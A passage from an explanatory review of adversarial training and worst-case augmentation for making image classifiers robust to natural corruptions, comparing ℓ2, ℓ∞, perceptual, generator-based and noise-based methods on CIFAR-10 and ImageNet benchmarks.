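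The two norms produce different attacks. For a small change δ, the loss rises by approximately δ·g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The largest possible rise within the budget is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\delta\cdot g = \varepsilon\|g\|_2, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\delta\cdot g = \varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

An ℓ2 adversary changes each value in proportion to its gradient, while an ℓ∞ adversary changes every value by the full ε, including values that hardly affect the answer. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 limits each change to one step, whereas an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 allows a change of 25 steps to a single value. Impulse noise, pixelation and blurred edges all change some values far more than others, so ℓ2 attacks may resemble them more, though nobody has tested this directly. Kireev and colleagues suggested that a distance closer to human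 perception might do better still, and their perceptual variant reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C.

The formula also suggests a method that needs less computation. If a small budget only adds a multiple of the gradient's length to the loss, engineers could penalize the gradient directly and skip the attack. Kireev and colleagues tried this with a tuned penalty weight and got 78.3% accuracy, about halfway between ordinary and adversarial training. The linear approximation therefore misses much of the benefit, even with a budget as small as 0.1.

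### Gaussian noise at a single strength

Gaussian augmentation, the obvious rival to adversarial training, minimizes an average over random changes:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss over all perturbations up to size ε, including no perturbation at all. Training on random noise covers essentially one size of perturbation, because noise in an image with thousands of values has almost exactly the same length every time. With 3,072 values and σ = 0.05, that length is 2.77, give or take about 0.04. The noise-training objective therefore doesn't require the network to perform well on smaller perturbations.

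Kireev and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images by adding noise of increasing strength and recording the average loss. A network trained only on noise with σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss just below that strength. Its loss was higher for stronger noise, as expected, but also for weaker noise. They call this σ-overfitting because the network has adapted to the strength of the noise as well as its type. The ℓ2 adversarially trained network showed no such dip in loss.

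Adding noise to only half the images in each batch fixes this, because the network also trains on clean ones. The best strength then rises to σ = 0.1, and corruption accuracy rises from 80.5% to 85.0%, higher than with adversarial training. The next table separates the three noise corruptions, which Gaussian augmentation partly trains for, from the other twelve (accuracy in %, group averages calculated from the paper's figures).

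| Training | Clean | Three noises | Other twelve | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 52.9 | 80.1 | 74.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 93.4 | 69.6 | 80.5 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 89.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget of 0.1 | 93.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 83.4 |

Outside the noise corruptions, adversarial training and half-batch noise perform equally well. Noise on every image does slightly worse there than ordinary training, so its whole gain comes from the noise corruptions, which resemble its training data. Adversarial training beats Gaussian augmentation only when every training image gets noise of the same strength. Ford and colleagues drew a new σ for each image, between zero and a maximum, which falls between the two versions in the table.

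Adversarial training does not need such mixing. When Kireev and colleagues varied the share of adversarial images in ℓ∞ training from 25% to 100%, using 100% did about as well as 75% and better than the smaller shares.

On ImageNet-100, σ-overfitting is worse. Training with noise on every image gave 46.7% corruption accuracy, below the 47.5% of ordinary training, and the best noise strength was the weakest one tried, σ = 0.001, or a quarter of a colour step. Noise on half the images gave 55.2%, though clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%. The network trained with noise on half the images still showed some σ-overfitting, since its loss peaked at about σ = 0.2, where it was 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45.

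### Full-size photographs

Tuning the budget helps much less on larger images. On the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored 47.5%, the best ℓ∞ network 47.7% and the best ℓ2 network 48.4%. The small ℓ2 gain comes from severe corruptions. At the mildest severity, the ℓ2 network scored 70.1%, compared with 70.9% for ordinary training, while at the strongest it scored 27.9%, compared with 25.4%.

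Kireev and colleagues used 100 classes because a full sweep on ImageNet would have taken too much compute. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested ResNet-50 networks that another team had trained on all 1,000 classes, at ℓ2 budgets up to 5. They were studying whether traits such as a preference for shape over texture predict robustness, but their results also show how robustness changes with the training budget. The corruption figures below are plain averages over 19 corruptions.

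| ℓ2 training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 40.9 | 34.9 |
| 0.03 | 75.8 | 42.1 | 33.6 |
| 0.1 | 74.8 | 41.9 | 32.9 |
| 0.25 | 74.1 | 42.0 | 32.1 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 38.8 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 34.6 | 28.2 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 30.7 | 25.5 |

The best gain is 1.2 points. Accuracy is nearly flat between budgets of 0.03 and 0.25, and the differences within that range mean little because there is only one network per budget. As on CIFAR-10, accuracy rises slightly at small budgets, then falls over a long range of larger ones.

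These budgets are even smaller once image size is taken into account. ImageNet images are so much larger than CIFAR-10 images that an ℓ2 perturbation must be seven times as large to change each value by the same average amount. The best CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 would correspond to 0.7 on ImageNet, where adversarial training at that budget already does no better than ordinary training. On large photographs, adversarial training helps less and stops helping at a smaller change per value.

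The sweep also helps explain the losses Rusak and colleagues found. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 60.5% clean accuracy and lost about ten points on corrupted images. In Gavrikov and Keuper's results, networks with clean accuracy of 62.8% and 56.1% lost six and ten points, respectively. The match is rough because the two studies used different norms and numbers of corruptions, but it supports the criticism that the early ImageNet tests used budgets far too large for corruptions. On ImageNet, a smaller budget removes most of the harm but brings little benefit.

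### Calibration

A network's probabilities are also useful, for instance in deciding when to pass an image to a person. A network is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts a network's predictions into bins by confidence, here 15 of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

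$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{15}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in the bin. If a network is 90% confident on every image and right on 70% of them, its ECE is 20%.

Ordinary networks become badly overconfident on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues also measured the error after temperature rescaling, a standard repair that divides a network's logits by one fixed number. They chose that number on the clean test images. Lower ECE (in %) is better:

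| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C, rescaled | ImageNet-100-C | ImageNet-100-C, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 3.9 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | – | 9.1 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training cuts the error by more than a third, and an ordinary network still has higher error after rescaling. However, adversarial training slightly worsens calibration on clean images. On ImageNet-100-C, ℓ∞ training makes calibration worse, and the small advantage of ℓ2 training disappears after rescaling. Half-batch Gaussian noise does better than ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training on both datasets.

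Calibration error alone is a poor basis for choosing the training budget. On CIFAR-10-C, it keeps falling as the budget grows, well past the point where accuracy peaks. Networks trained with large budgets are less confident in all their predictions, and a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would be perfectly calibrated but useless for classification.

### The price in resistance to attacks

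A network tuned for corruptions gives up most of its resistance to large attacks. Sridhar and colleagues attacked each of their networks with 20 steps of PGD at several strengths. For ResNet-18, accuracy in % was:

| ℓ∞ training budget | Corruptions | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.8 | 71.8 | 41.5 | 7.7 |
| 2/255 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 56.4 | 19.4 |
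| 4/255 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 65.5 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 12/255 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 65.2 | 52.5 |

Reducing the training budget from 8/255 to 2/255 raises accuracy on corruptions by 6.5 points but lowers it by 29 points under the strongest attack. The best training budget against an attack is larger than the attack, for example 4/255 for a 2/255 attack and 8/255 for a 4/255 attack. Sridhar and colleagues therefore advise training above the expected attack strength, which moves the budget further from the best one for corruptions.

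Training with a small budget still protects against small attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper tested ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ attack of 0.5/255. Under this attack, an ordinary ResNet-50 was still correct on 18.9% of images, while the network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, among the best on corruptions, was correct on 61.2%. An engineer who expects only tiny attacks can use a small budget to get both this protection and the modest gain on corruptions, but no single budget in these sweeps is best for both corruptions and attacks of 8/255.

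## Does training on realistic or perceptual changes work better?

Training on realistic changes works much better than ordinary adversarial training when test images have the type of corruption modelled in training, but the advantage shrinks on other corruptions. Researchers have replaced the norm ball with images that look similar to the original to a person, images from a generator that has learned real corruptions, and images that differ in one physical quantity, such as the length of a blur. Training on the most harmful image in a learned set usually gave about the same corruption accuracy as training on random images from that set, in studies that compared the two.

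### Measuring similarity with a neural network

Richard Zhang and colleagues proposed the learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) distance in 2018. It compares how a convolutional network responds to two images. Each layer of such a network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (activations) at each position. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, divides the layer by the square root of its number of positions, and joins all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is then

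$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

The original version also weights the layers to match human judgements.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used the unweighted version and compared it with human judgments. They showed online participants an image and an attacked copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of participants who noticed a difference. Even an untrained network gave a distance that matched human perception better than ℓ2.

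Their method, perceptual adversarial training, replaces the norm ball with an LPIPS ball. The largest loss M that the adversary can cause on one image becomes

$$M(\theta,x,y) = \max_{d(\tilde{x},x)\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)$$

The inner search is harder than in ordinary PGD because the limit itself depends on a neural network, so no formula projects an image back into the ball. Laidlaw and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the loss whenever the image leaves the ball:

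$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; L(\theta,\tilde{x},y) - \lambda\,\max\left(0,\; d(\tilde{x},x)-\varepsilon\right)$$

The version of the attack used in training skips the search for the best λ and the final projection, so it needs less computation but leaves some images slightly outside the ball.

Training on perceptual changes gave broader protection against attacks than standard adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks they tested, including spatial warping and recolouring. Their network scored 32.5% without training on any of these attacks, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 adversarial training and 0.5% after ℓ∞ training. Its accuracy on clean images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for a normally trained network.

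The evidence on natural corruptions is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues report a lower relative mCE than ordinary adversarial training, but low clean accuracy improves that score. When Kireev and colleagues tested one of the released ImageNet-100 networks, it scored 71.5% on clean images and 45.2% on corrupted ones. Their ordinary network, a smaller ResNet-18, scored 86.6% and 47.5%. The perceptual network lost 26 points to corruption, compared with 39 for the ordinary one, but was still less accurate on corrupted images overall. It was more accurate only at the two strongest severities, where it scored 36.6% against 35.2% and 29.1% against 25.4%.

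That network had a budget chosen for attacks, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the method. Kireev and colleagues tuned the budget for corruptions on CIFAR-10. They list two averages for the method, 80.6% and 82.4%, both below the 83.4% they got with ℓ2 adversarial training.

### Relaxing the perceptual limit

Kireev and colleagues kept the idea of LPIPS but removed the expensive part. Suppose the distance uses a single layer. Write the network as h(φ(x)), where φ computes that layer's activations and h does the rest. The adversary's problem is

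$$\max_{\delta}\; L(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

They introduce a slack variable s for the change in the activations, which turns the problem into an equivalent one:

$$\max_{\delta,\,s}\; L(h(\phi(x)+s),y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|s\|_2\le\varepsilon,\;\; s=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$$

The last condition links the activations to an actual image. Dropping it leaves

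$$\max_{s}\; L(h(\phi(x)+s),y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|s\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The adversary now searches an ordinary ℓ2 ball, and one gradient step is enough. But it can choose activations that no image could produce, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the original one. Some of the training may therefore go toward resisting these impossible activations.

The full method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), adds a separate change at the input, after the first convolution and after each of the four groups of layers that follow. Each change has its own limit, which grows with the size of the layer and shrinks with its depth:

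$$\varepsilon_l = \frac{1}{l}\cdot\frac{d_l}{d_{in}}\,\varepsilon$$

Here l is the layer's position, d_l is its number of activations and d_in is the number of input values. Kireev and colleagues chose this rule because it worked better than the other simple rules they tried, so the limits no longer come from human judgements of similarity. Their CIFAR-10 network still resisted a true LPIPS attack better than networks trained with ℓ2 attacks or with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, all of them tuned for corruptions.

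RLAT is also much faster than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, training took 1.8 hours with RLAT and 9.4 hours with theirs, compared with 1.3 hours for one-step ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training and 0.8 hours for ordinary training.

RLAT reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, compared with 83.4% and 48.4% for ℓ2 training. The CIFAR-10 gain is probably real, since three runs with different random seeds averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2. But all of it comes from the three noise corruptions and glass blur, where accuracy improves by 2.4 to 4.5 points. Accuracy on the other eleven corruptions falls very slightly on average.

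A better distance measure does not by itself make training protect against more corruptions, as the results on fog and contrast show. At the strongest severity, fog changes a CIFAR-10 image less than brightness does in ℓ2 (10.2 versus 13.0) but two and a half times as much in LPIPS (0.33 versus 0.13), so LPIPS correctly ranks fog as the more harmful of the two. Yet RLAT's accuracy was only 76.7% on fog and 62.6% on contrast, compared with 88.5% and 76.4% for ordinary training. It was also about a point worse than ℓ2 training on both.

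### Combining RLAT with augmentation

More usefully, RLAT adds to the gains from data augmentation. The table gives corruption accuracy (%) with and without RLAT.

| Other training method | CIFAR-10-C, without | CIFAR-10-C, with | ImageNet-100-C, without | ImageNet-100-C, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 84.1 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepAugment | 85.3 | 87.8 | – | – |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 88.5 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
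| AugMix with consistency penalty | 88.6 | 89.6 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet | – | – | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | – | – | 57.7 | 58.3 |

AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each image and penalizes the network for giving the copies different predictions. DeepAugment distorts images with an image-to-image network, and Stylized ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of paintings. Adversarial noise training uses noise from a generator trained to cause misclassifications.

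RLAT helps in every row, by 0.6 to 2.5 points when added to another method. Adding it to AugMix also cut the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 6.9% to 4.5%. But most of the benefit does not depend on perceptual distance. AugMix reached 88.3% on CIFAR-10-C with ℓ2 adversarial training and 88.5% with RLAT, a difference no larger than the variation between random seeds. With the consistency penalty, these figures were 89.0% and 89.6%.

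### Learning the set from pairs of images

A perceptual set makes no assumption about which corruptions will occur. An engineer who knows that fog is coming can use that knowledge instead. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator on pairs of images, each pair showing the same scene with and without damage. The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks that learn together:

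1. The encoder sees both images and describes the damage as a short list of numbers z, the latent code, with some uncertainty about each number.
2. The decoder g receives the clean image and z and tries to rebuild the damaged image.
3. The prior network sees only the clean image and predicts which codes are plausible for it, as a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each number.

The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes any gap between the encoder's codes and the prior's prediction. The engineer then discards the encoder and defines the perturbation set as

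$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \left\{\,g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\;x)\;:\;\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\right\}$$

Every u in an ordinary ℓ2 ball produces one altered image, so PGD can search over u exactly as it searches over pixel changes.

The quality of such a set depends on its generator. Wong and Kolter say the set should contain a close approximation of each real damaged image, and real damage should be likely under random draws from it. They prove that a generator with a good enough training objective meets both requirements, but note that autoencoders may not reach the theoretical limits in practice. The proof covers only pairs that the generator fits well, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a corruption missing from the training pairs.

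They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with the twelve benchmark corruptions other than noise, all at the strongest severity. They also held out three further corruptions, one each from the blur, weather and digital groups. The last column of the table shows accuracy when an attacker searches the learned set with ε = 10.2. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | Twelve corruptions | Three held out | Worst case in learned set |
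|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 16.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 20.6 |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial search over the generator | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Training with the generator works better than training directly on the corrupted images it learned from, probably because it blends corruptions and produces more varied examples. It also keeps clean accuracy within a percentage point of ordinary training, which ℓ2 training does not.

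Adversarial search adds almost nothing to accuracy on corrupted images. Compared with random draws, it scores 0.2 points lower on the twelve corruptions and 0.3 points higher on the held-out ones. It has a 12-point advantage only against an attacker who searches the same set.

The ℓ2 and AugMix networks came from other teams and had not trained on the test corruptions, and Wong and Kolter warn that these methods have different goals. On the held-out corruptions, which make for a fairer comparison, the learned set's lead over ℓ2 training falls from 16 points to 7. That is still a large gain, but the training set included corruptions similar to each held-out one, and the ℓ2 network's perturbation budget was probably too large for corruptions.

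A second experiment used photographs of about 1,000 real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at each point of the image. Training directly on the photographs gave 45.2% accuracy under varied lighting, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training over a learned set of lighting changes and 37.2% for training under a single light. Adversarial training was more accurate only in the worst case, by 35.4% to 27.1% at the largest radius. When an engineer already has plenty of real examples, they can be a better source of variety than a generator.

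### Snow and rain on traffic signs

Pairs are easy to make by program but hard to photograph, since nobody can take the same street picture in clear and snowy weather at the same moment. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, proposed a version that can do without them. Their model of natural variation, G(x, z), takes an image and a code z for the conditions and returns the image under those conditions. If the variation is known in advance, G can be a formula. Otherwise it can be a network such as MUNIT, which learns from two unmatched collections, for example clear signs and snowy signs, by separating what an image shows from the style in which it appears. The classifier then trains against the worst code in an allowed set 𝒵, so M becomes

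$$M(\theta,x,y) = \max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} L(\theta,\,G(x,z),\,y)$$

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of approximating the inner maximum. The first takes the least compute and draws one z at random, the second draws ten and keeps the most harmful, and the third runs ten steps of PGD on z. They trained a small convolutional network on 19,610 clear images of 14 types of traffic sign, each paired with an altered copy, and tested it on snow and rain at five severities. The table gives accuracy in % at the strongest severity, averaged over five runs.

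| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | below 70 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | below 70 | 54.0 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 29.7 |
| Generator at severity 5, one random draw | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Generator at severity 5, worst of ten draws | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Generator at severity 5, PGD | 75.8 | 62.8 |

On snow, all three generator methods show clear gains, with negligible differences between them. They also cut calibration error from over 30% to about 20%. On rain at this training severity, a random draw beats ordinary training by only 1.3 points.

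Milder training worked far better on rain. On the strongest rain, networks trained at severity 2 scored 66.1% with random draws and 70.2% with PGD, well ahead of those trained at severity 5. This was also the only accuracy comparison in which PGD beat random draws significantly (p = 0.016). Martínez-Martínez and colleagues don't explain why milder training worked better here, but the result resembles the earlier finding that the best norm budget is much smaller than the corruption it protects against.

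Two features of the design favour the generators. Standard adversarial training used a budget of 8/255, far larger than the budgets that work best against corruptions on CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size. AugMix ran without its consistency penalty, which added two points on CIFAR-10-C and seven on ImageNet-100-C in Kireev and colleagues' tests. The study also reports no test of a snow-trained network in rain, or the reverse. Robey and colleagues reused models of variation on datasets absent from training, but that tests familiar corruptions on new images, not new corruptions.

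The generator methods also took longer to train than standard adversarial training. Training with random draws avoids the ten PGD steps, but it was still slower because every draw has to pass through the generator. PGD on z was the slowest of the methods timed.

### One physical parameter, and too few images

Some corruptions need no generator because a single number describes them. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) defined sets of such corruptions for pictures of birds pasted onto landscapes. One set contains every motion blur of the bird up to a length of 15, and another contains every brightening or darkening of the bird up to a limit. The adversary tries a grid of values instead of following gradients, which makes the search close to exact. For lighting, it tries 33 levels in training and 65 in testing.

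Clarysse and colleagues call these changes directed because they remove information about the class instead of adding an unrelated pattern. With few training images, adversarial training on directed changes gave higher error under those same changes than ordinary training did. The same happened when the adversary covered a 2 × 2 patch of a CIFAR-10 image. With many training images, adversarial training on the patches helped, as expected.

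A linear model explains the harm. Each image has a label y of +1 or −1. Its first input is y·r/2, which perfectly predicts the label, and the other d − 1 inputs are random noise with variance 1. There are fewer training images (n) than noise inputs. The adversary can shift only the first input, by at most ε.

Gradient descent on such data ends up at the classifier that separates the training points by the widest margin. With so few points, the noise alone can separate them, by a margin γ of roughly √((d−1)/n). The classifier therefore uses both sources of evidence and weights each by the separation it provides:

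$$\text{weight on signal} : \text{weight on noise} \;=\; \left(\tfrac{r}{2}-\varepsilon_{train}\right) : \gamma$$

The adversary makes the signal look weaker in training, so the classifier relies on it less and on the accidental noise pattern more. That pattern is useless on new images. The error under an attack of size ε_test is

$$\Phi\left(-\,\frac{\left(\tfrac{r}{2}-\varepsilon_{test}\right)\left(\tfrac{r}{2}-\varepsilon_{train}\right)}{\gamma}\right)$$

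where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The error rises steadily with the training budget.

Clarysse and colleagues simulated the model with d = 1,000, n = 50 and r = 12, which makes γ about 4.5. If the attacker can shift the signal by 4, the formula gives an error of about 0.4% after ordinary training and about 18% after adversarial training against shifts of the same size. With 500 images instead of 50, the error after adversarial training falls well below 1%. The formula also holds for any fixed shift, not just the worst one, so in this model adversarial training also raises the error under randomly chosen lighting.

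In the theorem's model, ordinary training is always at least as good as adversarial training, because the signal is perfect and more data only reduces the harm. The theorem therefore does not predict the reversal on CIFAR-10, where experiments show that adversarial training starts to help once there are enough images. Clarysse and colleagues prove the same harm for small ℓ1 balls, so it is not limited to realistic sets. It arises there because the worst ℓ1 change falls entirely on the most informative input.

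Fog and low contrast also weaken the evidence for the class, so they could plausibly cause the same failure, though Clarysse and colleagues tested neither. The mechanism would matter most to an engineer who has only a few hundred pictures and wants robustness to a known kind of dimming or blur. Collecting more images, or first checking a network trained normally, would be safer than assuming that a well-matched perturbation set must help.

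## Does worst-case data augmentation work better than random augmentation?

Worst-case augmentation usually beats random augmentation by one or two percentage points of corruption accuracy when both use the same kinds of image change. It does much worse when the adversary can make those changes very severe.

Random augmentation trains on an average over a collection 𝒯 of alterations, such as rotations, colour shifts or noise:

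$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[L(\theta,\,t(x),\,y)\right]$$

Worst-case augmentation keeps the collection but replaces the inner average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} L(\theta,\,t(x),\,y)\right]$$

If one alteration in a thousand fools the network, random augmentation rarely trains on it, whereas an adversary searches for it every time. But the most harmful alteration may destroy the object, leaving the network nothing useful to learn. Each method therefore needs to limit its adversary, and these limits vary widely.

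### Adversarial noise training

Rusak and colleagues had found that existing adversarially trained networks did badly on ImageNet-C. They began by tuning a random baseline, fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half of each batch. The best noise strength, σ = 0.5 (half the full range of pixel values), raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4%.

Their adversary is a small network, the generator, that turns Gaussian noise into noise that harms the classifier more. With φ for the generator's weights and p_φ for the distribution of its noise, the objective is

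$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\left[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right] \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon$$

The generator does not take the image as input and processes each pixel separately. It can change the distribution of the noise values, but it cannot create spatial patterns or tailor the noise to a particular image. This makes it a much weaker adversary than PGD.

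1. Set the generator's starting weights so that it produces Gaussian noise.
2. Alternate between updating the generator to raise the loss and updating the classifier to lower it.
3. Leave half of each batch clean, add the generator's current noise to 30%, and add noise from saved earlier versions of the generator to the other 20%.
4. Every third of an epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images), train a new generator from scratch against the current classifier and swap it in, in case the old one is stuck.

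The learned noise is much more harmful than Gaussian noise. The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified half of the test images when Gaussian noise reached an ℓ2 length of 39.0, but learned noise had the same effect at a length of only 16.2. That length for learned noise rose to 31.8 after Gaussian training and to 95.4 after adversarial noise training.

The gain on the benchmark was smaller (accuracy in %, with the noise averages calculated from the paper's figures):

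| Training | Clean | Three noises | Other twelve | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 39.2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 58 | 47.1 | 49.4 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0 | 65 | 47.7 | 51.1 |

Unlike PGD training, adversarial noise training doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and it lowers fog accuracy only from 46% to 44%. But it beats tuned Gaussian noise by seven points on the noise corruptions and by only 0.6 points on the other twelve. When Rusak and colleagues varied the size of the generator, an arbitrary design choice, accuracy on those twelve ranged from 46.6% to 47.7%, a wider spread than the 0.6-point advantage. On MNIST-C, adversarial noise and tuned Gaussian noise tied at 92.4%.

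A second version of the generator links neighbouring pixels, so its noise forms small clumps a little like snowflakes. It raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%. Combined with Stylized ImageNet images, it gave the best result in the study, 52.6%, compared with about 52% for Gaussian noise and the same stylized images. Both combinations averaged about 50.5% on the twelve non-noise corruptions, so the adversary again helped only on noise.

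Much of the benefit may come from variety, because the generator's noise changed shape repeatedly during training and exposed the classifier to many distributions. When Rusak and colleagues left out the saved earlier noise, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to 48.9%, slightly below the Gaussian baseline. When they instead trained the classifier on random samples of the adversarial noise, it still reached 51.1% and lost only 0.4 points on the non-noise corruptions.

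The method took 80 epochs to train, while Gaussian training took 30 to 90. Each generator update also requires a gradient through the full ResNet-50, even though the generator has fewer than 1,000 weights.

### AdversarialAugment

DeepAugment randomly damages an image-to-image network, then passes photographs through it. It uses two such networks, one that enlarges low-resolution images and one that compresses and restores images. The damage comes in 26 hand-designed kinds, such as negating, scaling or zeroing weights. The damaged networks produce recognizable pictures with odd colours and textures.

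Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, replaced the random damage with a search. Their method, AdversarialAugment, leaves the pixels alone and changes the weights of an image-to-image network c. If φ_i is the list of weights in layer i and δ_i is the change to it, the adversary solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\,c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}\le\nu \;\text{ for every layer } i$$

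With ν = 0.015, a value that gave varied but meaningful CIFAR-10 images, each layer's weights can change by at most 1.5% of their length. The search runs PGD on the weights, taking a step that raises the loss and then shrinking the change in any layer that exceeds its limit. Finally, the method compares the new image with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images, and moves the new image closer to the original if the two differ too much.

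The table shows the effect of adding AdversarialAugment to other methods. For each dataset, it gives the best version of AdversarialAugment, which uses only the enlarging network on CIFAR-10 and four networks on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10-C score is the plain average error in %, and the ImageNet-C score is the mCE with AlexNet as the baseline. Lower is better for both.

| Other training method | CIFAR-10-C, without | CIFAR-10-C, with | ImageNet-C, without | ImageNet-C, with |
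|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.5 | 82.4 | 75.0 |
| AugMix | 12.3 | 9.4 | 77.1 | 72.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.9 | 12.4 | 73.0 | 65.5 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0 | 7.8 | 70.1 | 62.9 |

DeepAugment, the closest random counterpart, beats AdversarialAugment on its own, with 11.9 versus 15.5 on CIFAR-10-C and 73.0 versus 75.0 on ImageNet-C (lower is better). Calian and colleagues list this as a limitation. The comparison is uneven, because DeepAugment uses hand-designed operations that AdversarialAugment doesn't, while AdversarialAugment used four networks on ImageNet to DeepAugment's two. Adding the adversarial search to DeepAugment made CIFAR-10-C results slightly worse but improved the ImageNet-C score by more than seven points.

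The large drop in the first CIFAR-10-C row is partly due to a weak baseline, since the ordinary network was only 91.2% accurate on clean images. The paper's ℓ2 adversarially trained network, with an average error of 17.4%, is a better reference point. It did far better than AdversarialAugment on noise (13.9% error versus 26.8%) and far worse on weather (19.3% versus 10.8%), as is usual for training against small pixel changes. It was probably trained on perturbations too large for robustness to corruptions, because it still classified 67% of images correctly under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5.

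The method also depends on a suitable image-to-image network. On CIFAR-10, two of the autoencoders blurred the tiny images so much that classifiers trained with them reached only 75% and 78% accuracy on clean images, and their corruption error was close to that of ordinary training. The same networks were useful on ImageNet.

Each step of the worst-case search needs a forward and a backward pass through both the classifier and the image-to-image network for every training image. DeepAugment needs only one forward pass per image through the image-to-image network, and this can be done in advance. To save computation, Calian and colleagues trained on ImageNet images at 128 × 128 pixels, so their scores cannot be compared with those of networks trained at the usual size.

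### Overlap with the test corruptions

A network may score well on a corruption benchmark because its training images happened to resemble the corrupted test images. Eric Mintun and colleagues have raised this objection to augmentation methods in general. The overlap is obvious for Gaussian noise, and Rusak and colleagues put scores in brackets wherever a method had trained on a test corruption or one too similar to it.

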